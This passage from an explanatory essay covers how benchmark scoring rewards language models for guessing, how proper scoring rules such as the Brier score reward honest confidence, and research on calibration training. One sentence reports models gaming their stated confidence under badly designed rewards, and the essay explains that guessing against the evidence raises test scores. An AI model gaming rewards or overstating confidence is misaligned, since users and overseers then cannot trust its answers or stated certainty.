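"Rational" can also mean choosing the response that maximizes the expected score, regardless of what the evidence supports. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model with 30% confidence in its answer has an expected score of 0.3 if it answers and zero if it declines. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining.

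They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 75%, the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2), so a model that is 30% sure would expect to lose 1.8 points by guessing. The insurance company's 85% threshold comes from the same formula, since $85 is 0.85/0.15 times $15.

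Incentives seem to affect how often models guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes rewarding models during training for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward considerably reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

But the incentive to guess doesn't directly explain the nine-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy. A model can guess and still state a low confidence, and a test that scores only the answer doesn't reward stating 90% instead of 30%.

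To reward honest numbers, the score has to depend on them. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is proper. If the true probability is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is smallest when *q* = *p*. A model that is 60% sure expects a penalty of 0.24 if it says so and 0.33 if it says 90%.

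In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train models with a reward that combines correctness with this penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as one point for a right answer minus the squared error in confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Not every proper scoring rule works in this combination. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that is 50% sure of its best answer would expect −0.19 points for giving that answer and stating 50% confidence. It would score higher, at zero, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

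Models exploit badly designed rewards. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models gamed their stated confidence on practical datasets under some schemes where the reward for a right answer depends on that confidence.

Proper scores can also improve calibration without training. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models play a game with a proper scoring rule, then put a summary of their past over- and underconfidence in the prompt. This reduced average ECE by 58% across four models and three benchmarks. Feedback from other questions gives a model very little information about the answer to a new one, so much of the original error was probably a correctable habit rather than a lack of knowledge.

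### Matching the standard to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable standard | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a stated confidence | The diagonal | Accuracy at each confidence level, on questions like the user's own |
| Choosing which answers to check | Separation of right answers from wrong ones | AUROC, and the share of answers one can accept at a target accuracy |
| Finding a cause and a remedy | A noisy rational estimator | Noise between samples and wordings, how the researchers chose the questions, and the gap that remains |
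| Comparing models on different questions | A noisy rational estimator on each test | Distance from the expected curve, for several values of *k* |
| Comparing models with people | A noisy rational estimator with each group's own noise | The gap before and after allowing for noise |
| Judging whether a model should have guessed | The best response to the scoring rule | The rule the model was given, and its right, wrong and declined answers |
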